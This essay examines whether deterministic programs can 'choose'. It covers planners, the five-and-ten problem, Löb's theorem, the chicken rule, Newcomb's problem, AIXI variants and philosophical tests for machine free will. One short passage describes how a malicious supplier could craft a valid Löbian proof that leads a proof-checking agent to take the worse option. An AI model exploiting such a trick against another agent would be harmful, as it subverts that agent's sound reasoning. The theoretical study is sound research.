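A program can look ahead without choosing its move on the basis of what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network favoured the winning move in its middle layers but output a different one. The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead, and in 97% of these cases the part that estimates winning chances rated the position after the correct move more highly. The last layers tended to shift towards safer play, and counteracting this tendency let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles. So in these positions the network had represented a better action and its consequences, but something else determined its move. McCarthy's criterion requires both of his formulas,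 and a branching theory alone satisfies neither.

### "Could" as a planner's label

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses planning programs to explain what people mean when they say they could do something. A simple planner starts from the present state and collects all the states it has a way to reach. If it has a way to get from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable" from San Jose. It has to give its own basic actions this label from the start, or it couldn't begin its search.

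Yudkowsky thinks the human brain contains a planner of this kind, and that the label feels like "I could get there." In full, it means that I could reach a certain state by taking a certain action, *if I wanted*. Someone can therefore truly say that she could jump off a cliff even if it is physically impossible that she will. She would jump if she chose to, but the way her brain works means she will never choose to.

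This also explains why determinism can seem to threaten choice. Planners save time by ruling out states they have shown to be impossible, as an inventor would rule out a perpetual-motion machine. According to Yudkowsky, people who hear that the world is deterministic rule out all their actions except one. But a perpetual-motion machine would fail whatever the inventor decided, whereas the action a planner rejects would have worked if the planner had selected it.

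Yudkowsky also says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that just outputs the only action it can output, because the algorithm must first consider several. This is true of a program that has to find the answer for itself, but not of one that looks up its action in a table. Even then, somebody or some other program had to compare moves to fill in the table.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post called "poke" raised a good objection by comparing people with the planet Mars. Someone who knew no astronomy might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, and after learning better might still insist that it could be anywhere "if it wanted to". That would only mean that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. Yudkowsky would reject the comparison, since Mars doesn't compare orbits and then move to the best one. He told another critic that "Choosing does not require that it be physically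 possible to have chosen differently." Comparing options is a real difference between planners and planets, but "poke" can still ask why that difference means the planner *could* have done something else.

The other objection, in a comment signed by Scott Aaronson, was that people could presumably do many things their algorithms might never list, such as jumping off a cliff in an odd costume. If so, "could" can't just refer to a label that a planner has already attached.

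### A machine that knows it has choices

Manuel and Lenore Blum add the agent's awareness of its own options, which McCarthy left out. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they describe a Conscious Turing Machine with many processors. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a small piece of information to a competition. The winning piece enters a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The Blums count these broadcasts as the machine's conscious thoughts. The original design involves chance, but they make it deterministic by replacing the chance events with numbers from a fixed formula.

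Suppose the machine is playing chess. One processor's message that several moves are possible wins the competition, so all the other processors receive it. Some of these processors then submit moves and their consequences until the machine selects a move. This takes time, during which the machine has the information that it has at least two options and will take whichever it rates best.

The Blums conclude that a deterministic machine can "rightly" believe in its own free will. But they define free will as the ability to violate physics and deny that any animal or machine has it, so by that definition a machine that believed it had free will would be wrong. It can still rightly believe that it has several options and that its own computation will select one of them. The machine does have what the Blums call the "feeling" of free will, which is its conscious thinking while it works out what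 its possible actions would lead to, and the "exercise" of free will, which is choosing the option it believes most useful. Their definition of free will is unusually demanding, since libertarians generally think that the laws of physics leave room for more than one choice, not that people break them.

The Blums disagree with Lloyd about where the feeling comes from. They think it comes from recognising that there are choices to make and that making them takes more computation, rather than from being unable to predict the result. The example of the decaying atom supports them, because the person watching the Geiger counter can't predict the decay but doesn't feel that she is choosing it.

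They also describe a machine with an added processor whose messages always override the others, which lets an outside operator control its decisions. They don't count its deliberation as autonomous, although they would if it had only acted under a threat of pain or death. The machine might list the same options as before, but comparing them would no longer affect what it did.

### Ability and its representation

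These accounts explain well why a program that has to find the best action must represent several. It can't select corridor A by comparison unless it also has an estimate for B. But a program can represent actions it can't perform and fail to represent some that it can.

If the fire door has shut corridor B but the robot's map doesn't show it, the planner will label the far end of B "reachable" although the robot can't get there. If the map also leaves out a service passage, the right motor signals would take the robot through the passage, but the planner will never evaluate that route. McCarthy gives a similar example from chess. A reader can learn from a newspaper column that she has a checkmate in three moves before she has worked out how to do it. A program that hasn't searched that far may have the same winning moves available without representing them.

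The 1969 definition deals with these cases because it concerns what the program's outputs would do, regardless of what the program represents. A planner's label is correct if some sequence of its outputs would lead to the labelled state. The definition also correctly implies that Locke's man cannot leave the locked room, since no signals to his muscles would get him past the bolt.

On its own, though, it counts too much as ability. In the example, part 3 stays at 0 and always sends 0. But if we cut its line and send a 1 at time 0, part 2 jumps straight to 4. So part 3 "can" make part 2 jump to 4, although nothing inside part 3 selects its signals. McCarthy's later theory also requires such selection. Corridor B is an option for the robot if the signal for B would take it down B, and if the program would send that signal if its estimates ranked B best. This describes the robot's ability, not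 just how its program represents that ability. An engineer can test the first condition by sending the signal herself, and the second by changing the estimates.

The definition is also a mechanical version of the traditional view that people can do what they would do if they chose to, and it has the same weakness. According to the definition, Lehrer's man with an aversion to red candies could take one, whether we cut at his nerves or after his organ of will, because either cut replaces the decision that his aversion prevents. Part 1 is a simpler example. It sends 2 at time 0 because its state is 0, and it would have sent 1 only if it had started in another state. We can use the definition to work out what a signal of 1 would have done, but not whether part 1 could have sent one.

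An incompatibilist will therefore say that the important kind of possibility is still missing. *Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes such an objection to Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman, who had claimed that artificial intelligence could reconcile free action with scientific knowledge. Fisher replied that nothing in artificial intelligence could do this, because science requires necessity and free action requires possibility. He is right that none of these accounts makes corridor B objectively possible. But he assumes that free action needs this kind of possibility, and compatibilists deny that it does.

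McCarthy's letter suggests why programmers can set that dispute aside. He says philosophers focus on what someone "could have" done because they are interested in praise and blame. A robot mostly needs to determine what it can do next. It can consider what would result from going down A and from going down B, even though it will do only one. A list of only the objectively possible actions would not help, because the robot would have to finish choosing before it could make the list.

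## What should a machine conclude about an action it will not take?

The delivery robot takes its estimates for the two corridors from a map, so it can compare them without working out what its own program will do. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, can't always compare its options without also reasoning about which one it will take. If it knows its own code, it may be able to prove that it won't take corridor B, and this can make the comparison useless. In standard logic, "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. So once the agent has proved that it won't take B, it can prove that if it takes B it will arrive in 6 minutes. It can also prove that if it takes B it will arrive in one second, and that if it takes B it will never arrive.

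Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't help by itself. To find the chance of arriving on time given that it takes B, the robot divides the chance that it takes B and arrives on time by the chance that it takes B. If it is certain that it won't take B, both chances are zero and the answer is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. For him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can ask what each press would produce. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and only one action happens, so it isn't obvious what it means for that action to be better than the others.

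### A program that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Slepnev (2010) describes a program that seems to escape the difficulty. Suppose the program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, its only goal is to maximize its money, and its simple world gives it the value of the note it takes. The program has its own code and the code of the world. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for theorems of the form "if the program takes this note, it gets this amount". Then it takes the note with the highest amount it has found.

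Short proofs show that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10, so the program takes the $10. The theorem about the $5 has a false "if" part, but the program can't prove this while it is choosing. If it proved that it won't take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $5 yields a million dollars, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would then take the $5, so it would have proved something false. That can't happen if the axioms of arithmetic are sound, meaning they prove only truths.

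Slepnev concludes that a deterministic program with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider actions it won't take. He accepts that his result can count as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account in *Possibility and Could-ness*, which treats "could" as a label that a planner attaches to states it can reach.

However, the program's length limit has to be long enough for the search to reach the ordinary proof about each note, and the world's code does not specify that length. If the program instead stops as soon as it has a proof that settles the matter, it can go badly wrong.

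### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant change the program slightly so that it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5, even though taking the $5 doesn't yield more.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

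The argument for the theorem uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that S has a proof. Then the system can prove both S and that S has a proof, so it can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it has a proof. So if S has a proof, P is true, which is what S states. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

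In the case of the two notes, let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The search will then find a proof that the $5 yields more, so the program will take the $5.
3. The world will pay $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The program will not take the $10, so "if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" has a false "if" part and is also true.
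5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can prove this from the code of the program and the world.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The program therefore finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious" because the $10 looks worthless only because the program doesn't take it. More time to think doesn't help, since the program found the proof through a long search. The program needed to know what would happen if it took the $10, but it used the "if … then" of logic, which doesn't answer that question.

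*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects to the second step. Even if P has a proof, the program might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop. To rule this out, the program would have to know the order in which it will find proofs. The alternative is a program that looks only for a proof of P, but it is hardly interesting that such a program can take the wrong note.

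The objection fails against the program above because that program acts only on proofs that favour the $5, so no other proof can stop its search. The program is lopsided, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", but the design is plausible. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* discusses programs that keep a fallback action and abandon it only for something they can prove to be better. That is a sensible way to build a cautious machine, but the machine has the same flaw if its fallback is the $10.

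Fallenstein also describes a design that avoids the problem. The program takes a note only if it can prove that doing so yields at least $7. It needs a theorem only about the action it actually takes, and such a theorem can't be true just because its "if" part is false. To take the $5, it would have to prove something false. However, nothing in the design makes it look for an option that pays more than $7.

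The poster is right that the order of proofs matters for a program that treats both notes alike and acts on the first proof that settles the matter. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10 here, because the ordinary proof is very short. Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) why trying short proofs first doesn't always work. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that it would be best for its algorithm to follow.) If the world does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the ordinary proof has to cover that calculation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof can ignore the calculation, because it never uses what happens when the program takes the $10.

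In the same post, Slepnev describes a program that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can use Löb's theorem to construct a valid proof that leads the program to take 5 instead of 10. So checking that a proof is valid isn't enough to protect a machine.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, which Slepnev presents in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The program first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. If it finds none for any action, it finds an amount for each action and takes the one with the highest amount. People call the first step the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

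Suppose the program could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. From the world's code, it can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. It can't get both amounts, so it could prove that it won't take the $10. But then the rule would make it take the $10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, the program therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can find only the correct amounts, so it takes the $10.

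The rule stops the program from proving which note it will take, but it doesn't make the rejected action objectively possible. The program is still deterministic, and someone with a stronger proof system can prove which one it will take. For the debate about whether deliberation crowds out prediction, this means the program can never become certain that it won't take a particular option, because that certainty would make it take the option.

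The repair has several costs:

- The program needs what logicians call a halting oracle, which reports whether a proof exists at all, however long. No real computer can do this.
- The program deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge, as Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, puts it. He adds that it isn't clear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.
- The rule is hard to carry over to probabilities. A program could take any action to which it gives probability 0, but in one framework this may only push the probability up to an infinitesimal amount.

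Benson-Tilsen also gives a reason to think that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable. He considers programs that know the order in which they check possible amounts for each action, and keep the first amount they can prove. Suppose a program choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note first checks whether taking the $5 yields 5 and whether taking the $10 yields 0. His theorem implies that it takes the $5. If it starts with the highest possible amount for each note, it takes the $10. He proves that starting with the highest amount is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the actions yield. This order works much like the chicken rule, because an action the program could prove it won't take would get the highest possible score. The result covers only a narrow class of programs, all with a halting oracle.

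### Not knowing what one's own code implies

These programs have no uncertainty about logic. They know everything that follows from their code, or at least whether a proof of it exists. But a real reasoner can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether 8,051 is prime, and may reasonably think it about as likely as not. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a theory of this logical uncertainty might let an agent coherently consider a computation doing something it won't do. The agent has the code but hasn't worked out the result, so both notes remain epistemically possible for it.

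The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues published in 2016. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. Simple computer programs trade these contracts, and the method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If prices failed to reflect a pattern that a simple program could detect, some trader could make such profits by exploiting it. So the prices often become sensible well before anyone has a proof.

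This deals with dividing by zero, but not with actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose the agent faces the two notes every day and starts out nearly certain that the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5. A trader who knows better would like to bet that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. But this bet pays off only on the rare days when the agent takes the $10, so the trader makes almost nothing and the bad estimate can persist.

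A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post gave a more extreme example. Action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5, but the agent is 99% sure that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of its "if … then" statements are then true, so checking them against the facts would not expose the mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant also discuss the suggestion that an agent always has some uncertainty about its hardware. It may be confident that it will take the left path but allow for a cosmic ray that damages its circuits and makes it go right. But it will expect the right path to be terrible, because it is malfunctioning in the cases where it imagines taking it. If that is why it always goes left, it has made the same kind of mistake as the program that takes the $5.

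The other suggestion is to make the agent try each action now and then. If it takes the $10 on one random day in a hundred, the traders can settle their bets, and the agent will eventually learn that the $10 is better. If it then keeps taking the other note one day in a hundred, it loses an average of 5 cents a day. That loss is small, but no one would want a machine to test every option this way when some are disastrous.

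### Newcomb's problem

The answer has been easy so far because we can work out what taking the $10 yields from the world's code alone, without looking at the program that chooses. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" gives the same answer, since if we cut the program's output line and send the signal for the $10, the result is $10. Slepnev's readers suggested a similar test for telling serious theorems from silly ones. He replied that a world doesn't come divided into the agent and everything else. It may contain other copies of the agent, which the agent has to find for itself, and then it isn't clear which lines to cut.

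The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
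|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kocurek compares three theories of what to do in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. They differ in what they hold fixed when the agent considers an action. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let p be the agent's present credence that the million is in the box.

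| Theory | What the agent supposes | What happens to the contents of the opaque box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It performs the action | They stay fixed, because the action can't affect them | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Evidential | It learns that it performs the action | They vary with the evidence that the action provides | $990,000 | $11,000 |
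| Functional | Its decision algorithm selects the action | They vary, because the prediction depends on what the algorithm selects | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, and the other two recommend taking one. A program that simulates the problem runs the agent's code twice, once to determine whether the box is filled and once to get the agent's choice. To compare the options, a causal theorist changes only the result of the second run, while a functional theorist changes both results. Slepnev's proof-searching programs also take one box, because they can prove that taking one yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000.

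Experiments don't settle which is right. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes but takes only one on a few random days, and the predictor knows the agent's habits but can't foresee the random days. On those days the agent will find the opaque box empty and conclude that taking one box is worthless. An agent that normally takes one box but takes both on a few random days will get $1,001,000 on those days and conclude that it should switch to taking both. Both agents learn what happens when they depart from their usual policy, but not what would happen if they had a different policy.

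The evidential and functional theories have different implications in another example. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a brain lesion that some people are born with causes both cancer and smoking. On the evidential theory, people shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. On the functional theory, they may as well smoke if they enjoy it, because nothing their decision algorithm selects affects whether they were born with the lesion. Causal decision theory leads to the same conclusion.

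Functional decision theory also has a strange consequence when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. It still recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because if the agent's algorithm selected both boxes, the predictor would probably have left the million out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who introduced the theory, accept this. Many others find it absurd, since the agent can already see the money.

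Supporters of functional decision theory stress that agents who follow it tend to end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) imagines that Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so Schwarz thinks that rational twins will confess and serve five years, although irrational twins who stayed silent would do better. On his view, doing well in such a case does not prove that an agent is rational. That is a fair point about two people in separate cells, but it is harder to accept for an engineer who is about to install the same program in a thousand machines, because she does choose what all of them will do. But she is choosing which program to install, and causal decision theory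 can already recommend one that cooperates with its copies.

### Supposing that an algorithm gives a different answer

Functional decision theory also brings back the original difficulty. What an algorithm selects for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if it selects both boxes, supposing that it selects one is like supposing that 7 is even. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of these.

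Kocurek thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. "The agent's decision algorithm" can name one particular function, or it can be a description like "the tallest person in the room", which could have applied to somebody else. Read as a description, "suppose my decision algorithm selected one box" asks the agent to imagine having a different algorithm, which it could have had. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to give the theory's usual recommendations.

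It is also the right reading for most people, who don't know which function describes their decisions. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function describes its decisions and would remain certain while supposing that the function gave a different answer. Kocurek grants that such certainty could be reasonable for an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

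Impossible suppositions seem to break the rules of probability. If we suppose that A is both true and false, A and not-A both seem to get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this objection confuses the agent's use of "not" with the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent may use "not" so that A and "not A" are both true. The theorist can describe this state of mind using the ordinary "not", and the probabilities then obey the usual rules.

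Kocurek suggests that reasoning about the impossible, in general, means trying out other interpretations of our words. To work out what would follow if 7 were even, we look for a reasonable way to reinterpret the terms so that "7 is even" is true, then see what else is true under that interpretation. He concedes that this isn't a complete theory, because which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context.

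That concession seems important. In the case of the two notes, we can let the program's name stand for some other program that takes the $10, leave the world's code alone, and get the right answer. In Newcomb's problem, we also have to decide whether the predictor's copy changes its meaning, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about this. Kocurek has made it respectable to suppose the impossible, but an engineer would still have to specify what the machine should vary.

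Proof length doesn't tell us what would really follow from an impossible supposition either. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that short proofs do. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 yields a reward of 5, and action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

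Action 1 would intuitively yield 10, because arithmetic is consistent as far as anyone knows. Yet there is a fairly short proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. If the agent takes action 1, it must have proved that action 1 yields 10. Arithmetic can also prove that the agent takes action 1, because running the code confirms it. So arithmetic proves that the payment is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payment is 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

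### Actions as inputs, and actions as predictions

AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, avoids all these problems by placing the agent outside its world. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. It drops or discounts those that have predicted its observations badly, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward.

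AIXI predicts what it will observe *given* its actions. It assigns no probability to the actions themselves, so it never divides by zero and never proves that it won't do something. Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic". Like Alexei, it can choose any of its actions as if pressing a button. But AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so it can't consider the hypothesis that it is part of the world, or that the world contains another AIXI.

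Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to change this. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal distribution to predict actions and observations as one sequence. Each action the agent takes increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about its world, roughly as in evidential decision theory.

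Researchers had generally assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple environment that sends back whatever bit the agent has just sent. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the distribution never settles on predicting the copied bit with near certainty. AIXI's own distribution does settle on that prediction.

The universal distribution leaves some probability for the sequence stopping, so its probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Surprisingly, rescaling them to add up to 1 fixes the failure in any deterministic environment that is in AIXI's original class and never stops. The predictions then converge on the truth whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

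Both results are about the worst case. The bad sequence of actions isn't computable and is effectively adversarial. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. The positive result is also limited, because it covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that never takes the $10 could meet this standard perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it did.

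Wyeth and Hutter favour another version, reflective AIXI. It uses an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle, so the agent's hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. A computer could approximate reflective AIXI increasingly well over time, but the design still assumes unlimited computation. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

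*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction much further. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each including the agent, its environment and any other agents. They predict their own actions together with everything else, and learn about themselves by watching what they do. This conflicts with the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

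Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that have to predict each other. If two agents run similar programs, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. In a case like Twinky and her clone's, an agent that reasons this way expects one year in prison if it stays silent and five if it confesses, so it stays silent. The agents don't need to see each other's code. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer symbols to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses already favours those in which the two are somewhat similar.

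The central assumption is that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy because adding one agent's actual policy to a second agent's hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy, which must then be added to the first agent's hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues end this regress by proving that a predictor exists that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Given a grain of truth, they show that the agents' predictions converge on the truth and that each agent's policy comes close to the best response to its own beliefs.

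These results are about ideal agents that start from all computable universes, so they don't show that any practical program would learn to cooperate. The agents also rely on evidential reasoning, so anyone who thinks the smoking example refutes that reasoning will object to them on the same grounds. And an agent's best response to its own beliefs can still be the worse option. The convergence theorem covers only its predictions about what happens in the universe it is in, where it may take the $5 every day. If it believes that the $10 yields nothing, taking the $5 is the best response to that belief, and nothing it observes will correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to show that agents approach an equilibrium based on the true relations between them.

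An agent that predicts itself therefore needs to estimate what it would get by taking the $10 without relying on its record of taking it. In a simple world, it can read the amount from the world's code, as the delivery robot reads 6 minutes from its map. If the world also contains copies or predictions of the agent, it has to determine which of them would change along with its choice, and it can't determine that from logic or its own past behaviour.

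## Can a machine that runs on fixed rules have free will?

Many people would say that the delivery robot doesn't choose corridor A, because it only does what its code makes it do. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The robot's code and inputs fix its output.
2. So, given its code and inputs, it could not have taken corridor B.
3. So it could not have taken corridor B.
4. Anything that could not have done otherwise made no choice.
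5. So the robot made no choice.

Step 3 drops the words "given its code and inputs", so "could" can change meaning before step 4. Step 4 sounds obvious if we imagine that a shut fire door blocks B, since the robot would not get through however its comparison came out. But the first two steps don't show that B is blocked for this robot. It would have gone down B if its estimate for B had been 3 minutes instead of 6.

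If "could" keeps the meaning it has in step 2, then step 4 means that nothing makes a choice if its prior state and circumstances fix what it does. An incompatibilist may accept that, but it isn't specific to computers. In a deterministic world, a woman's brain and surroundings fix whether she walks home, so by the same argument she makes no choice either. Libertarians can consistently apply the argument to the robot alone, because they think some human choices are undetermined. They then need to defend that claim about people, since facts about code don't support it.

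In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, Maier discusses a version of the argument about programming. He accepts that a calculator given 4 + 4 is not free to answer anything but 8. But he thinks AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, is very different, because no simple list of instructions produces its moves. If "programmed" just means that some underlying process produces the behaviour, human brains are programmed too.

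AlphaZero seems to differ from the calculator because it compares moves, while the calculator never compares 8 with other answers. The trained network's complexity can't explain the difference, because the network is still a fixed set of calculations.

Maier adds that step 1 is false of many AI systems, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently at different times. This does little to support the case for machine free will. Programs often get such variety from a formula that produces random-looking numbers, and step 1 is true again if we count the formula's starting number as an input. If the numbers come from physical noise, step 1 is false, but connecting a noise source to the robot wouldn't give it a choice any more than the atom detector did.

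### List's three conditions

List proposes that we judge machines by the same three conditions as people:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

For each condition, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it, applying his principle that our best theories are our guide to what is real. Dennett sometimes took being an agent to be nothing more than being usefully predictable as one. For List, such predictability is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

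The evidence for agency is that we understand many AI systems better by considering what they represent and aim at than by following their low-level operations. Critics reply that a language model, a program trained to predict text, merely produces statistically likely words. List answers, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate beliefs may help a program predict text, so training could produce states that work like beliefs. Whether it has done so is largely a matter for experiment.

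He argues that machines have alternative possibilities for the same reason he gives for people, which is that explaining something as an agent's action presupposes that the agent had options. For example, people who ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping.

For a state to have causal control over an action, the system must be one that would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. The robot's estimate that A is quicker meets both conditions, because the robot would not have taken A without it, and with it would still take A tomorrow even if the exact voltages in its circuits were slightly different. List therefore thinks the estimate explains the route better than the voltages do.

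List attributes free will to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person rather than her brain. He also thinks well-organised companies can have free will, since economists explain a firm's behaviour by its options and its goal of profit. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the test.

### The chess program

List weakened his test as he revised the paper. His draft of late 2024 required it to be "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent that chooses. By March 2025, he asked only for good explanatory reasons to view it that way, and he kept this wording in the later version, which is to appear in the journal *Synthese*.

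The change matters for an objection he considers in both the early and the late version. A chess program scores every legal move and plays the one with the best score, so it seems to have a goal, options and control. But we can also describe it as a function that maps each position to the next, without mentioning goals or options, and it seems odd to say that such a thing has free will.

In 2024, List could answer that viewing the chess program as an agent isn't indispensable, because the description without agency works. Good explanatory reasons for viewing it as an agent are easier to find. For example, someone playing against the program has a good reason to think of it as trying to trap her queen, because this helps her defend. List now says that we shouldn't attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily clearly superior". He thinks the chess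 program fails this test because the description without agency is feasible and, by some standards, simpler.

List would be right about noughts and crosses, since anyone can write out the whole function as a table. But nobody can write out a table for chess. The practical way to specify the function is to say that the program plays the legal move with the best score, and that description again refers to options and a goal. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. If the argument is right, the chess program passes his test after all. Maier would welcome that result, since AlphaZero is his main example of a machine that may have free will.

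List's notion of agential possibility leads to a different reply. A move is agentially possible for the program if it is consistent with the program's beliefs, goals and surroundings. But the position and the program's scores fix the move, so only one move is agentially possible unless there is a tie. The same is true of the robot. If it estimates 4 minutes for A and 6 for B and prefers the faster route, it takes A, whatever its exact voltages. Corridor B is open to the robot until the comparison ends, and the robot would take B if B came out best, but B is not agentially possible.

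This reply would exclude chess programs, however complicated they are. But it has the awkward consequence that fixing the robot's rounding errors could take away its free will. If errors that don't appear in any description of its beliefs and goals sometimes sent it down the slower corridor, both corridors would be agentially possible, but only until the errors were fixed. List could avoid this by following decision theory and counting every legal move as an option, whatever the program's scores imply, but then the chess program would meet the condition again.

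### Agents built on language models

List aims to provide a test, and doesn't claim that any existing AI system passes it. Martela (2025) claims in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some do. He argues that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting have "functional free will". These agents can set themselves goals, break the goals down into plans and adjust the plans as they go.

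Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela found that two agents meet the three conditions. One is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is an imaginary drone called Spitenik. Spitenik can help show what the conditions imply, but it is not evidence about existing machines, because the author decides how it behaves. So the claim about current systems rests on Voyager, although Martela told The Debrief that his approach is "broadly applicable" to others.

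Martela says that we need to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict their behaviour. Suppose Voyager digs downwards because it needs iron and has stored the information that iron is underground. We can predict the digging from the goal and the information. Adding that Voyager has free will improves the prediction only if "free will" means having goals, options and control. Martela uses the term that way, but an incompatibilist can accept everything he says about Voyager's goals, options and control and still deny that it has free will.

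List dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests that a better kind of free will exists at the level of physics, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. But the word is useful to incompatibilists, because it signals that Martela has left out the kind of possibility they care about.

Maier wants more than a useful explanation, because we can usefully describe a marionette as if it were choosing even though it isn't. On his account, a being has free will if it regularly faces several options and its choices among them take effect. He borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Steward, in which a dolphin has several routes to the same place and settles which one it takes. A rock rolling down a hill doesn't settle anything about its path. Maier argues that AlphaZero appears to consider its moves and choose one, and that we should accept this appearance because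 the objections to it fail.

Behavior that looks like deliberation is weaker evidence of it in programs than in dolphins, because a program could play the same moves as AlphaZero by looking them up in a table. AlphaZero does compare moves, but people know this more from its design than from watching it play.

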